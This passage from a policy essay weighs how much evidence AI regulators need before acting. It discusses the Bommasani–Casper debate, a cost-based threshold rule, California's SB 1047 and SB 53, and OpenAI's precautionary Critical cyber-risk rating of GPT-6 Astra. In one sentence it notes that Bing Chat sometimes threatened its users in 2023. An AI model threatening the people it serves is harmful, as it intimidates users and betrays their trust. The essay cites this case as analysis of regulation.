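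Their argument about bias in the evidence is better. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Harms that are hard to measure also leave less evidence than harms that are easy to measure, and a disaster that has never happened leaves none. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Even if each launch had a 28% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). If companies hold the evidence and the worst harms are rare, a regulator that waits for proof will tend to act too late.

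Bommasani and colleagues reasonably reply that a premature rule can also do lasting damage. A law that requires a particular safety test might oblige developers to keep running it long after better tests appear. They still want governments to act. Their 2024 article also supported evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring, and in a 2025 article in *Science* they argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Casper and colleagues consider the 2024 proposals too vague and worry that companies could use them to delay regulation.

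The decision rule removes much of the disagreement. A duty to report test results has little downside if it turns out to be unnecessary. If C1 is 0.1 and C2 is 9, the threshold is about 1%, so weak evidence is enough, provided that the reports would help prevent the harm. A ban on a valuable model might have a C1 of 9, which raises the threshold to 50% if C2 stays the same. A regulator can therefore consistently require strong evidence for the ban and very little for the reporting duty.

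California has roughly followed this pattern. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, saying that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to disclose information. The remaining dispute is over how much particular rules would cost and how much to infer from missing data. Casper and his co-authors have the stronger case on missing data, at least when the developer could have produced the data and chose not to.

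### "Cannot rule out" as a default

Regulators can also settle ambiguous cases with a default rule that applies until someone produces better evidence. OpenAI applied one to itself in August 2026. As Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Although it had not shown that Astra was that dangerous, OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

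On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. It began releasing the model two days later, but gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities. A company that waited for proof would have left the stricter controls off during those weeks in August. The precaution turned out to be justified, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often such a rule would cause false alarms.

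What a regulator does by default when evidence is uncertain changes a developer's incentives. If the regulator restricts only models that someone has proved dangerous, a developer benefits from running few, weak tests. If it restricts every model until someone rules out danger, the developer has to pay for good tests to get the restrictions lifted. The EU Code leans towards the second approach, because it makes the developer justify its view that the risks are acceptable and endorses precaution where scientific data are incomplete. SB 53 requires developers to disclose their assessments but does not make them prove that a model is safe before release.

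Nobody can rule out a danger completely, though, so "ruled out" needs a probability threshold, such as the 10% from the example with costs of 1 and 9. OpenAI also wrote its own rule and decided when the rule applied. A competitor with the same results could have announced that it had "found no conclusive evidence" of a Critical capability and carried on. A regulator could prevent this by imposing one default on every developer. It would also have to specify in advance which results would lift the restrictions, or a developer with a safe model would have no way to get them lifted.
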